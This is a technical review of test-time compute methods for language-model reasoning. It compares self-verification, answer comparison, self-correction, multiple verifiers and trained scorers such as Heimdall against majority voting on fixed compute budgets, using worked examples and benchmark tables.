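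### Implicit scaling

Zhao and colleagues found that verification became more accurate as the pool of answers grew, even though every extra wrong answer is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. They call this implicit scaling. To remove the effect of a rising pass@N, they tested only questions where the pool contained at least one correct answer. They also left out questions that majority voting already got right, kept the number of checks per answer at 50, and didn't use pairwise comparisons.

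The paper's explanation is that correct answers vary in quality. Some skip a step or contain a harmless mistake, and the verifier may score them lower as a result. A larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one that is both correct and carefully written.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that 5% of the answers to a question are correct, but only a fifth of those, or 1% of all answers, are clear enough to outscore the wrong ones. A pool of 20 answers has a 64% chance of containing a correct answer and an 18% chance of containing a clear one, so the verifier picks a correct answer in 28% of the pools that contain one. With pools of 200, that rises to 87%.

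But this assumes that no wrong answer scores even higher. If one answer in 500 is wrong but more convincing than any correct one, the success rate is 27% with 20 answers, 58% with 200, and only 2% with 2,000. Adding answers can therefore lower the success rate, and an experiment that stops at 200 answers cannot rule this out.

The rise in accuracy doesn't confirm that better writing is the cause either. It shows that the highest scores went mostly to correct answers, which could also happen if some correct answers use a method that is easy for Gemini to follow. A better test would have people rate the reasoning in the selected answers and see whether it improves as the pool grows. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) comes close to this by comparing automatic marking of final answers with manual marking that also considers the reasoning. The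 gap between the two persisted at different pool sizes, whereas it should have shrunk if larger pools led to the selection of more rigorous answers. However, the paper used different selection methods, so this is only weak evidence against the better-writing explanation.

Implicit scaling is also compatible with the limits of retrying that Stroebl and colleagues describe, because their tests only pass or fail a program, whereas an average of 50 verdicts can rank answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models a pass-or-fail verifier, with a random choice among the answers it accepts. If the generator is right 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, the success rate on pools with at least one correct answer falls from 21% with 20 answers to 14% with 200. With a verifier this lenient, a larger pool helps only if the scores distinguish between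 the answers it would accept.

### Comparing answers and rewriting them

Scores stop being useful when too many answers score high. On MATH, the top three answers to a question had an average score of nearly 90%, and checking alone got 457 of the 500 questions right, three fewer than majority voting. Adding pairwise comparison raised this to 467, and it added ten correct answers on LiveBench Math, three on LiveBench Reasoning and one on AIME.

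If two answers reach different results, they must diverge somewhere, and that is a good place to look for an error. The model lists the points where the two disagree, traces each back to its source, makes the best case for both sides and decides between them. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models often overlook mistakes but can recognise them when told where to look.

Later work supports comparing answers. *V1* (2026) describes the same problem on programming tasks, where a model that scored solutions one at a time gave most of them top marks, such as 10 out of 10. On a set of hard problems, comparing solutions in pairs raised accuracy from 40.2% for a single answer to 63.9%. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) extends comparison to groups of four, with 128 candidates per problem. On competition mathematics and a set of reasoning games,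 its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest alternative's, and it could match that alternative's accuracy with 17–41% less compute.

The second aid is the rewriting at the start of each check. Reasoning step by step before committing to a claim helps a model to solve a problem, but the result can be hard to check. A theorem with separate lemmas makes it clearer what each step relies on. The researchers tested this on 1,080 answers to 54 of the hardest MATH problems and 120 answers to six AIME problems:

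| Way of checking | MATH: correct answers rejected | MATH: wrong answers accepted | AIME: correct answers rejected | AIME: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rewriting | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Without rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Parts checked in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

Rewriting made little difference on MATH, and six AIME problems are not many, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for comparisons. Rewriting also doesn't suit some questions. One type of LiveBench question asks the model to fill the gaps in a proof from a numbered list of expressions, so the answer is a string of numbers, which doesn't work well as a theorem. Self-verification got 10 of these 44 questions right, one fewer than majority voting.

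### How well models checked answers without help

These results depend on elaborate prompts. To test models without them, Zhao and colleagues built a small benchmark from difficult cases left over from their experiments. Each entry has a question, a correct answer and a wrong one. In one task the model judges a single answer, and in the other it sees both and must pick the correct one. The last column below gives the odds multiplier, TPR/(1 − TNR).

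| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct pick from a pair | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 1.7 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.5% | 3.2 |
| Random guessing | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.0 |

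A verdict of "correct" from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost no evidence that the answer was correct. The two reasoning models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did better, especially at comparing answers. Asking a model five times and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. This lowered GPT-4o's score on pairs to 35.4% and raised o1-preview's to 92%.

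The researchers hand-picked these cases from ones that had caused trouble, so the scores probably understate how well the models would check ordinary answers. The models are also old. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had newer models choose among eight of their own answers to each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer to 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct one for only 41.9%. That is 36% of the possible improvement over a single answer, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 70% of the possible improvement on AIME with its 10,000 checks per question, although on only 15 problems and with 200 answers to choose from. These smaller models from 2026 evidently still had difficulty picking out their own correct answers.

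### SETS: correcting the answers that fail a check

The search by Zhao and colleagues discards an answer that scores badly, whereas in *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) the model tries to repair it. The model writes multiple answers and checks each one. If it judges an answer to be wrong, it writes a new version based on the earlier attempts and criticisms, and checks again, up to a set number of rounds. A majority vote over the final versions then selects the answer. The model uses its checks only to decide which answers to revise, not to rank them.

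Chen and colleagues measured each method's budget by the number of tokens it produced. On planning, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, SETS improved accuracy by up to 10.9% over the alternatives, which included majority voting with and without a self-check. They plotted each method at its best settings for each budget, which may favour SETS slightly because it had two settings to adjust and most of the others had one.

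The benefit depended on how well the model checked its own work. Gemini 1.5 Pro was good at checking travel plans, where it could compare each plan with a list of explicit constraints. It caught 94% of the wrong plans, and 97.5% of the plans it rejected were wrong. Two rounds of correction raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 54.4%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, started at 94.8% accuracy on MATH, and only 15% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Two rounds of correction lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. When nearly all answers are correct, even a fairly low rate of false alarms means that most attempted corrections are to answers that were already right.

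SETS did not replace training for reasoning. With the same number of tokens, a model using SETS in its ordinary mode did worse than the same model using a simple majority vote in its long-reasoning mode, though adding SETS to the long-reasoning mode improved results further. Small models seem to lack the skill to check and correct their own answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that two self-correction methods did worse than using the same number of tokens for more samples. When these models picked the best of their own samples, they scored 8 to 17 points below majority voting.

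### Multi-Agent Verification: different checks instead of repeated ones

Fifty checks with the same prompt may all miss the same error, so Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, used a variety of verifiers. They prompted two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, to check different aspects of an answer, such as its calculations or its logic, using different methods, such as working step by step or looking for edge cases. This produced 20 verifiers, and they used separate validation questions to choose a set for each subject. Each verifier approves or rejects an answer, and the answer with the most approvals is selected.

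Choosing answers with the verifiers did better than majority voting in 25 of 32 comparisons, which covered eight generators and four benchmarks with 16 answers per question. It never did better for GPT-4o, the strongest generator on every benchmark. Some of the largest gains were for weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 62% to 75% on a coding benchmark. With 256 answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash to each MATH question, the verifiers reached 69%, while majority voting and a trained scorer levelled off at around 61%. On small compute budgets, the method did worse than either because each answer needed several checks.

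To test whether variety helps, Lifshitz and colleagues also compared each set of verifiers with the same number of checks by its single best member. The varied set did better in seven of eight comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its advantage was only 0.4 to 2.3 points. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the result ranged from 8 points better for GPT-4o-mini's answers to 6 points worse for Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Variety probably helps, but on this evidence most of the benefit comes from checking several times.

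## Solving against checking on a fixed compute budget

Using Gemini 1.5 Pro or other models to check answers usually worked better than majority voting over the same number of answers. But the checks often took many times as much compute as the answers, and that compute could have been used to generate more answers instead. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared checking answers with generating more of them on the same compute budget.

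### The cost of a check

A language model with P parameters performs roughly 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution is T tokens long and a check is λ times as long, S solutions with V checks each take 2P(TS + λTSV) operations. Dividing by 2PT, the cost of one solution, gives

C = S(1 + λV).

C is the compute budget, measured in solutions. Majority voting has no checks, so its C is just S, the number of solutions. If a model writes 16 solutions and checks each 32 times, as GenRM usually does, and a check is twice as long as a solution, then C is 16 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 1,040, the same as for 1,040 unchecked solutions. Writing the 16 solutions takes only 1.5% of that compute.

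The formula assumes that the same model solves and checks. It also leaves out the compute needed to read the problem and the solution before each check, though reading takes less compute per token than writing. Singhi and colleagues took λ from the maximum lengths they allowed (1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check), not from measured averages. For these reasons, their results are best read as rough multiples.

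### Voting against a generative verifier

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve 128 problems from MATH, with up to 256 solutions per problem and 32 checks per solution. The checker was a copy of the same model, fine-tuned in a similar way to GenRM on example checks written by GPT-4o.

With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. This is how Zhang and colleagues had compared methods, and it makes checking look efficient. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, the verifier needed 8 times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. They found the same pattern with other models and tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

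| Model | Test | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA Diamond | Prompted | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
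| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting was better at low budgets in every case, and the verifier was better at high ones. Most of the gains are small, and the test sets are small too. If the gains are percentage points, the 3.8% gain on MATH is about five of 128 problems, and the 2.5% gain on GPQA is fewer than two of the 64 questions used. The doubling on AIME 2024 is harder to dismiss, though Llama-3.1-8B presumably solved few of those problems to begin with.

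The verifier helped most on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, its accuracy was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms, which would raise 40% to 52%, for example. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier matched the accuracy of the same model with only a prompt using as little as a sixteenth of the compute. Most of the experiments needed at least 32 checks per solution for good results, which suggests that single checks were unreliable, though a better verifier might need far fewer checks.

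### Why voting stops improving

Voting could not have benefited from 128 times as much compute, because its accuracy levelled off at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH.

Voting picks the most common answer among the samples, which converges to the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40%, the most popular wrong answer has 30%, and all others are rare. Voting then succeeds about 68% of the time with 16 samples, 91% with 128, and almost always with 1,000. If the correct answer has a probability of only 10% and the popular wrong one still has 30%, voting succeeds about 9% of the time with 16 samples and almost never with 128. With enough samples, accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep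 learning, describes voting as a weak verifier for this reason, since repeated samples can reinforce a shared misconception.

A verifier can help in the second case. Sixteen samples contain at least one correct answer 81% of the time, and best-of-N selects it if a correct solution outscores every wrong one, however common the wrong answer is. A weighted vote selects it only if the correct solutions score, on average, more than three times as high as the solutions with the common wrong answer, because there are a third as many of them.

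However, the verifier must also avoid overturning correct majority answers, as Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Suppose that voting solves 70 of 100 problems and that the samples contain a correct answer to 10 more. A verifier that picks the correct answer for 6 of those 10 but overturns 5% of the 70 correct majorities gains only 2.5 problems over voting. At 9%, it would do slightly worse than voting. This is one reason voting is hard to beat when the generator is already good.

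The same reasoning applies to Zhao and colleagues' search, which cost $650 per question. More votes had stopped helping there too, so they would have been a poor use of the money. A user with a large budget must choose between checking, a stronger model and longer reasoning in each attempt. With a small budget, more votes are usually the better choice.

### What the reasoning model's result shows

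QwQ-32B needed 4 times the compute to match voting and 16 times for its 2.5% gain, compared with 8 and 128 times for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show that long reasoning made the checks more worthwhile.

Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, also needed only 4 times the compute to match voting on MATH. The two small models used trained verifiers with λ = 2, while QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B used prompts with λ = 1. With 32 checks per solution, the lower λ alone nearly halves the compute per solution, from 65 to 33 units. The problems also differed. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5% is less than one problem.

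The multiples also depend on where voting levels off. The largest configuration for Llama-3.1-8B, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, uses 16,640 units of compute. That is about 128 times the compute for the 128 solutions at which voting stopped improving, so the 128-fold figure may be a comparison of these two amounts. If voting had levelled off at 32 solutions, the same configuration would have used 520 times as much compute as voting. An earlier plateau might therefore explain the 512-fold figure for Qwen-2.5-7B, in which case that figure is weak evidence of how well the model checks answers.

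The models also differ in how much compute a solution can take. QwQ-32B has four times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and could write up to 32,768 tokens per solution, 32 times as many. One QwQ-32B solution could therefore take 128 times as much compute. Much of that probably goes into checking, since reasoning models often review and revise their work before they answer. To isolate the effect of long reasoning, one would have the same model check the same solutions with long reasoning on and off, and count the compute for both.

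### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

A user who does pay for checks still has to decide how many solutions to write. With too few, there may be no correct one to find, and with too few checks, the verifier may miss it. Singhi and colleagues worked out the best division for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH as follows:

1. They measured accuracy for numbers of solutions and checks per solution up to 128 each.
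2. For each total budget, they found the number of solutions that gave the highest accuracy, and did the same for the number of checks.
3. They fitted a power law to each series.

The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions (10^0.57) and 2.5 times as many checks of each (10^0.39). If the best split of a budget of 272 were 16 solutions with 8 checks each (at λ = 2), the best split of a budget of 2,720 would be about 59 solutions with 20 checks each.

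That plan uses about 2,400 units of compute, slightly under budget. When there are many checks, total compute is close to λSV, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. Their sum is 0.96 because the researchers fitted them separately.

The exponents for the other models differ, but solutions grow faster than checks in each case. A tenfold budget would mean 5.6 times the solutions and 2.1 times the checks for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 4.9 and 2.7 times for Llama-3.3-70B. Singhi and colleagues summarise this as scaling solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than checks. That factor is roughly the ratio of the exponents, not the number of solutions per check.

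One plausible reason is that repeated checks of a solution remove only random error, and each check removes less than the last, whereas a new solution can take a different approach. But these are fits to three models on one benchmark, and the best split between solving and checking would presumably be different for a verifier that needed fewer checks to reach a reliable verdict.

### A cheap scorer combined with voting

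Singhi and colleagues left out trained scorers, which add very little compute. Montgomery and colleagues trained one with only 1.5 billion parameters on ten reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems. It learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. It reads only the final write-up of a solution, not the long chain of thought before it.

The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The table shows its accuracy with a single answer and with different ways of choosing from 32:

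| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

On its own, the scorer did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests. A single wrong solution with a very high score is enough to make best-of-N pick a wrong answer, but it has little influence in a weighted vote. The weighted vote was 0.5 to 2.2 points better than plain voting. A rule that lowers the score of answers with few supporting solutions did about as well.

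The generative verifier was Heimdall, a reasoning model trained to check solutions (see "Heimdall: training a long-reasoning verifier by reinforcement learning"). Checking 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem once each took about 155% of the compute used to write them with Heimdall, compared with 2% with the scorer.

Combining the scorer with voting was 6.1% more accurate than using Heimdall at 5 × 10^15 operations per problem, and 2.5% more accurate at 10^16. With two checks per solution, its best setting, Heimdall overtook the combination at about 2.2 × 10^16 operations, enough to write about 35 solutions without checking them.

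The largest advantage, 15.3%, comes from a comparison at an equal running time of 13.8 minutes on one graphics processor. By the paper's timings, this is enough to write and score 16 solutions. Writing one solution and having Heimdall check it twice takes almost 13.8 minutes, and doing this for two solutions takes 13.9. Heimdall therefore had only one or two solutions to choose from, so the result is very weak evidence of how well it checks. At 15.7 minutes, about the time needed for four solutions, the advantage was only 2.8%, and beyond 22.5 minutes Heimdall was ahead.

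The scorer is the better choice on a small budget, since it adds almost no compute and makes voting slightly more accurate. But Heimdall became worthwhile at a much smaller budget than the verifiers in Singhi and colleagues' main experiment. If their eightfold figure refers to the 128 solutions at which voting levelled off, Llama-3.1-8B needed a budget of about 1,000 solutions to break even, compared with about 35 for Heimdall. Heimdall also needed only two checks per solution instead of 32. This is some evidence that better checks make checking worthwhile on smaller budgets, although the generators and problems differ too.

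### Verifiers that vary their effort

Checking every solution equally thoroughly wastes compute if most are easy to judge. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier, FlexiVe, that starts with several quick checks without long reasoning. If enough of them agree on where the first error is, or that there is none, FlexiVe accepts their verdict. Otherwise it runs slow checks with full reasoning, one for every eight quick ones and always at least one.

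In Zhong and colleagues' 2025 preprint, quick checks used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than slow ones. Without special training, only 39–56% of the errors that quick checks reported were real. The researchers therefore trained the quick mode with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for locating the first error and penalizing unsuitable length.

Suppose that a quick check uses a thirtieth as much compute as a slow one, and that a slow check runs only when eight quick checks disagree, which happens on 20% of solutions. Each solution then takes, on average, as much compute as 8/30 + 0.2 ≈ 0.47 slow checks. But the quick checks can agree and still be wrong. If all eight miss the same error, the slow check never runs.

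FlexiVe is part of a pipeline that also reduces the compute used for solving. Reasoning models often keep writing after they have found the answer, so whenever the solver writes a word of hesitation such as "hmm", the pipeline prompts it to judge whether its solution is complete. If the solver judges that it is, the pipeline sends the solution to FlexiVe. If FlexiVe finds an error, the solver gets the criticism and writes one new solution, which becomes the final answer without another check.

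The preprint tested this with a 14B reasoning model. Stopping early, without any verification, cut token use by a third on AIME 2024 and by more than half on CNMO, a set of Chinese olympiad problems. It also lowered accuracy on CNMO from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding FlexiVe with eight quick checks brought CNMO accuracy back to 55.5%. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 73.3% on AIME 2024 and from 43.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. The pipeline, including verification, used 96% as many tokens as the solver alone on AIME 2024 and 80% as many on CNMO.

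So checking need not increase total compute if the system saves enough elsewhere. This is a reasonable reply to Singhi and colleagues, but it doesn't refute them. The AIME gains amount to about five problems and two problems, and a fair comparison would also let majority voting stop its solutions early and use the saved compute for more votes. The version published in 2026 reports 83.3% on AIME 2024 for the full pipeline. It also reports that FlexiVe found errors better than GenPRM-32B, another generative verifier, with about 2.3 times less compute. This shows that FlexiVe is an efficient verifier, but not that checking is better than voting.

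Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, also vary the effort across candidates. Their algorithm has a fixed budget and several kinds of check, each of which uses a known amount of that budget. It directs the checks to the answers that look as if they can be confirmed with the least budget. It confirmed more good answers than competing methods with the same budget. They used a fixed set of candidates, so they did not test whether to generate more.

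### Evidence from 2026

Later work also compares checking with letting the model reason longer in its first attempt. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a controller to decide when a model's first answer needs checking. On 500 MATH problems, selective checking gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for checking every answer, and changed fewer right answers into wrong ones. But allowing the model up to 8,192 tokens for its first attempt gave 76.0% with 28% fewer tokens in total. On GSM8K, a longer first attempt also matched selective checking and used less compute. Dip, Zhou and Zhang recommend adjusting the length of the first attempt before adding any checks.

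*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares step-by-step checking with voting over answers from the open model Qwen3-14B. Both methods may abstain when confidence is low. The verifier generated about 45,000 tokens per problem and processed another 72,000 as input, while one attempt at solving generated about 5,300 and processed 800. Matching the verifier's token budget therefore means comparing it with 8 votes if only generated tokens are counted, or 19 if input tokens are counted too.

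Over three runs, the verifier approved 105 answers, of which 92 (88%) were correct. When all 8 votes agreed, 29 of 35 answers (83%) were correct. The difference is less than two problems in 35, which is too small to show that either method is better.

Other papers show how to get more from each check. *V1* reports that comparing solutions in pairs still beats scoring them one at a time when both methods have the same total budget for generating and checking solutions. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), the verifier proposes specific errors and then tests whether each is real. With the same limit on rejecting correct solutions, this method caught at least as many incorrect solutions as a vote over repeated verdicts at every budget shown, up to 128,000 tokens per solution. Such improvements should lower the budget at which checking becomes worthwhile, but it is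 unclear by how much.

It is also unclear whether the result of Singhi and colleagues holds for the strongest models of 2026. Better verifiers need fewer checks, which favours checking. But better generators leave fewer wrong majorities to correct, which favours voting, and their remaining errors may be harder to detect (see "Fifteen models checking each other's answers"). The tests with Qwen3-14B and similar open models don't show which effect is larger for the strongest models.

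Majority voting isn't available for tasks such as writing code, but there is still an alternative to a generative verifier that takes almost no compute. In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) select programs by how confident the model was in its tokens. On hard problems, wrong programs had slightly higher average confidence than correct ones, so they favour solutions that begin with low confidence and end with high confidence. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, from 65.7% for a single answer to 69.7%.

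## Heimdall: training a long-reasoning verifier by reinforcement learning

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) at ByteDance had a reasoning model judge solutions at length and rewarded it for correct verdicts. Its accuracy in judging solutions to competition problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. The training used no example checks, whereas GenRM learned from checks that another model had written with access to a reference solution.

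### Rewarding the right verdict

Shi and Jin collected competition problems with known answers and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write 16 solutions to each. A program labelled each solution 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong) by comparing its final answer with the answer key. Shi and Jin then removed the long chain of thought from each solution and kept only the write-up that follows it.

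The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them, and ends with a 1 or a 0. The reward is 1 if this verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise, so the average reward is twice the accuracy minus one. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes responses more likely when they receive more reward than expected, and limits how far each update can change the model. According to Montgomery and colleagues, Heimdall started as the same model that wrote the solutions.

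This scheme deals with lucky guesses better than filtering checks by their verdict does. A guess gets a reward of 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average reward is zero, while sound reasoning averages more. Training should therefore favour sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning itself. The drawback is that it also favours any other way of predicting the correct verdict.

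### Leaving out the easiest and hardest problems

One such shortcut is to judge the problem instead of the solution. Suppose that a training set has 100 problems with 16 solutions each. On 30 problems every solution is right, on 30 every solution is wrong, and on the other 40, half are right. A verifier that accepts everything on the easy problems, rejects everything on the hard ones and guesses on the rest is right 80% of the time. It would be useless for best-of-N, because it cannot tell apart two solutions to the same problem.

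Shi and Jin therefore dropped every problem whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. In the example, this lowers the shortcut's accuracy to 50% and its average reward from 0.6 to 0. A verifier trained on all the problems was less accurate, and the difference grew as training went on.

The filter only partly removes the shortcut. A problem with 15 correct solutions out of 16 stays in the training set, and a verifier that accepts all 16 is right 94% of the time. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to each problem would remove the shortcut, but Shi and Jin describe no balancing beyond the filter.

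The same shortcut can inflate a verifier's test results. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet score answers to factual questions and measured how often a correct answer outscored a wrong one, counting a tie as half. The figure was 85.5% when the two answers could come from different questions, but 73.5% when they came from the same question, as in best-of-N selection. Heimdall's accuracy figures pool solutions to all problems, so they may be partly inflated too.

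### Accuracy, reasoning length and repeated checks

The figures of 62.5% and 94.5% are for solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Shi and Jin also used these problems to pick the best version of the model during training, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, given only a prompt, judged 80.9% of the solutions correctly on AIME 2024 and 75.3% on AIME 2025. Heimdall overtook it on AIME 2024 after fewer than 20 training steps.

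The starting accuracy of 62.5% was very low. Montgomery and colleagues found that the same solver gets 67.0% of AIME 2024 answers right, so a verifier that accepted every answer would probably have scored slightly higher.

Heimdall's accuracy rose fastest at the beginning of training, while the length of its responses fluctuated. Later, the responses grew steadily longer and accuracy rose slowly towards 94.5%. Shi and Jin think that by then the model was learning to judge the hardest cases, which take more reasoning. This is plausible, but training changed more than the length of the responses. To isolate the effect of length, one would have to limit the finished model's reasoning to different numbers of tokens.

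The effect of repeated checks is easier to assess because the model stays the same. Shi and Jin sampled 64 solutions to each problem and 64 checks of each solution, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose to 97.5% on AIME 2024 and levelled off at about 96.0% on AIME 2025. If Heimdall's mistakes were independent, the majority verdict of five checks, each 94.5% accurate, would be wrong only about 0.15% of the time. With 64 checks, the error rate on AIME 2024 was still 2.5%, so Heimdall must have misjudged some solutions repeatedly.

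False acceptances and false rejections both became rarer with more checks, and the overall accuracy limits how common each can be. On AIME 2025, about 54.2% of the solver's answers are correct and 45.8% are wrong, and an accuracy of 96.0% means 4 wrong verdicts per 100 solutions. Heimdall would accept 8.7% of the wrong answers if all 4 were false acceptances, or reject 7.4% of the correct ones if all 4 were false rejections. Its TNR was therefore at least 91% and its TPR at least 92%, and acceptance by a majority of checks multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by at least 11.

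### Pessimistic verification

To choose among solutions, Shi and Jin combine Heimdall's verdicts with the number of solutions that agree. They group the solutions by final answer and treat each check as a piece of evidence about that answer. An answer with only a few checks may have a high average by luck, so they subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

score(a) = r(a) − α × ln(N × M) / (Nₐ × M + 1).

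Here r(a) is the average verdict over all checks of solutions with answer a, N is the total number of solutions, M is the number of checks per solution, and Nₐ is the number of solutions with answer a. The constant α, which Shi and Jin set to 0.1, controls the strength of the penalty. They call the method pessimistic verification because it penalizes an answer more when there is less evidence about it.

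Suppose that a solver writes 16 solutions and Heimdall checks each 4 times. Three solutions have different wrong answers that Heimdall always rejects. The other 13 have these answers:

| Answer | Solutions | Checks that accept it | Average verdict | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.930 |
| Common wrong answer | 7 | 7 of 28 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.236 |
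| Rare wrong answer | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

Majority voting returns the common wrong answer, and the rare wrong answer has the highest average verdict. Pessimistic verification narrowly picks the correct one. With one more rejection, the correct answer would score 0.880 and lose to the rare wrong one. A larger α gives more protection against such flukes. With α = 0.5, the correct answer would still win, by 0.80 to 0.58. Montgomery and colleagues chose 0.5 when they used a version of this rule with their small scorer. If α is very large, the penalty outweighs the verdicts and the method becomes majority voting.

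Shi and Jin compared their method, pessimistic verification, with scoring each solution separately, as Zhao and colleagues had done with Gemini. It did better when there were few checks, because under separate scoring a single mistaken verdict could then promote a wrong answer. It also did better when there were many solutions, which Shi and Jin attribute to grouping them by answer. Like majority voting, grouping is not practical for proofs.

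### Results on AIME 2025

| Solver | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Single answer | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Majority voting, where it levels off | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Pessimistic verification, 16 times the compute | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Pessimistic verification, 256 solutions with 64 checks each | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Pass@256 | 93.3% |
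| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pessimistic verification, 64 solutions with 16 checks each | 93.0% |

The rise from 54.2% to 70.0% is weak evidence for the verifier, because majority voting also reaches 70% with enough solutions. Shi and Jin do not state how they divided the 16-fold budget. If they counted responses, it would cover four solutions with three checks each. At best, checking reached the limit of majority voting with less compute (see "Solving against checking on a fixed compute budget").

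The 83.3% result is more impressive, since adding more votes would never have achieved it. It means solving four more of the 30 problems than with voting. But it took 16,384 checks per problem, enough compute to write about 25,000 solutions.

The remaining selection shortfall was 10 points, or three problems. On four problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct. Heimdall selected the correct solution on one of these problems and missed it on the other three, which required spatial reasoning. Shi and Jin note that the model Heimdall started from is weak at spatial reasoning.

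Heimdall trained only on one model's solutions, but it also correctly judged about 90% of solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini figure is weaker evidence of Heimdall's skill, because Gemini was usually right and a verifier that accepted every solution would also have scored well. Checking solutions with Heimdall improved Gemini's accuracy less than the other solvers'.

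### Proofs and a synthetic dataset

Heimdall's training problems all had short final answers. To see whether its skill at checking answers carried over to proofs, Shi and Jin chose ten national olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write a proof for each. They changed the prompt so that Heimdall had to check every step instead of the final answer. Experts judged two of the proofs correct. Heimdall accepted both and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. It seemed to have trouble with unstated assumptions.

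Heimdall judged nine of the ten proofs correctly, but a verifier that rejected every proof would have scored eight. Heimdall's advantage comes from accepting the two correct proofs, and two are too few to estimate a TPR. Shi and Jin suggest adding proofs to the training data, which requires a way to grade them (see "DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs and the checker's own objections").

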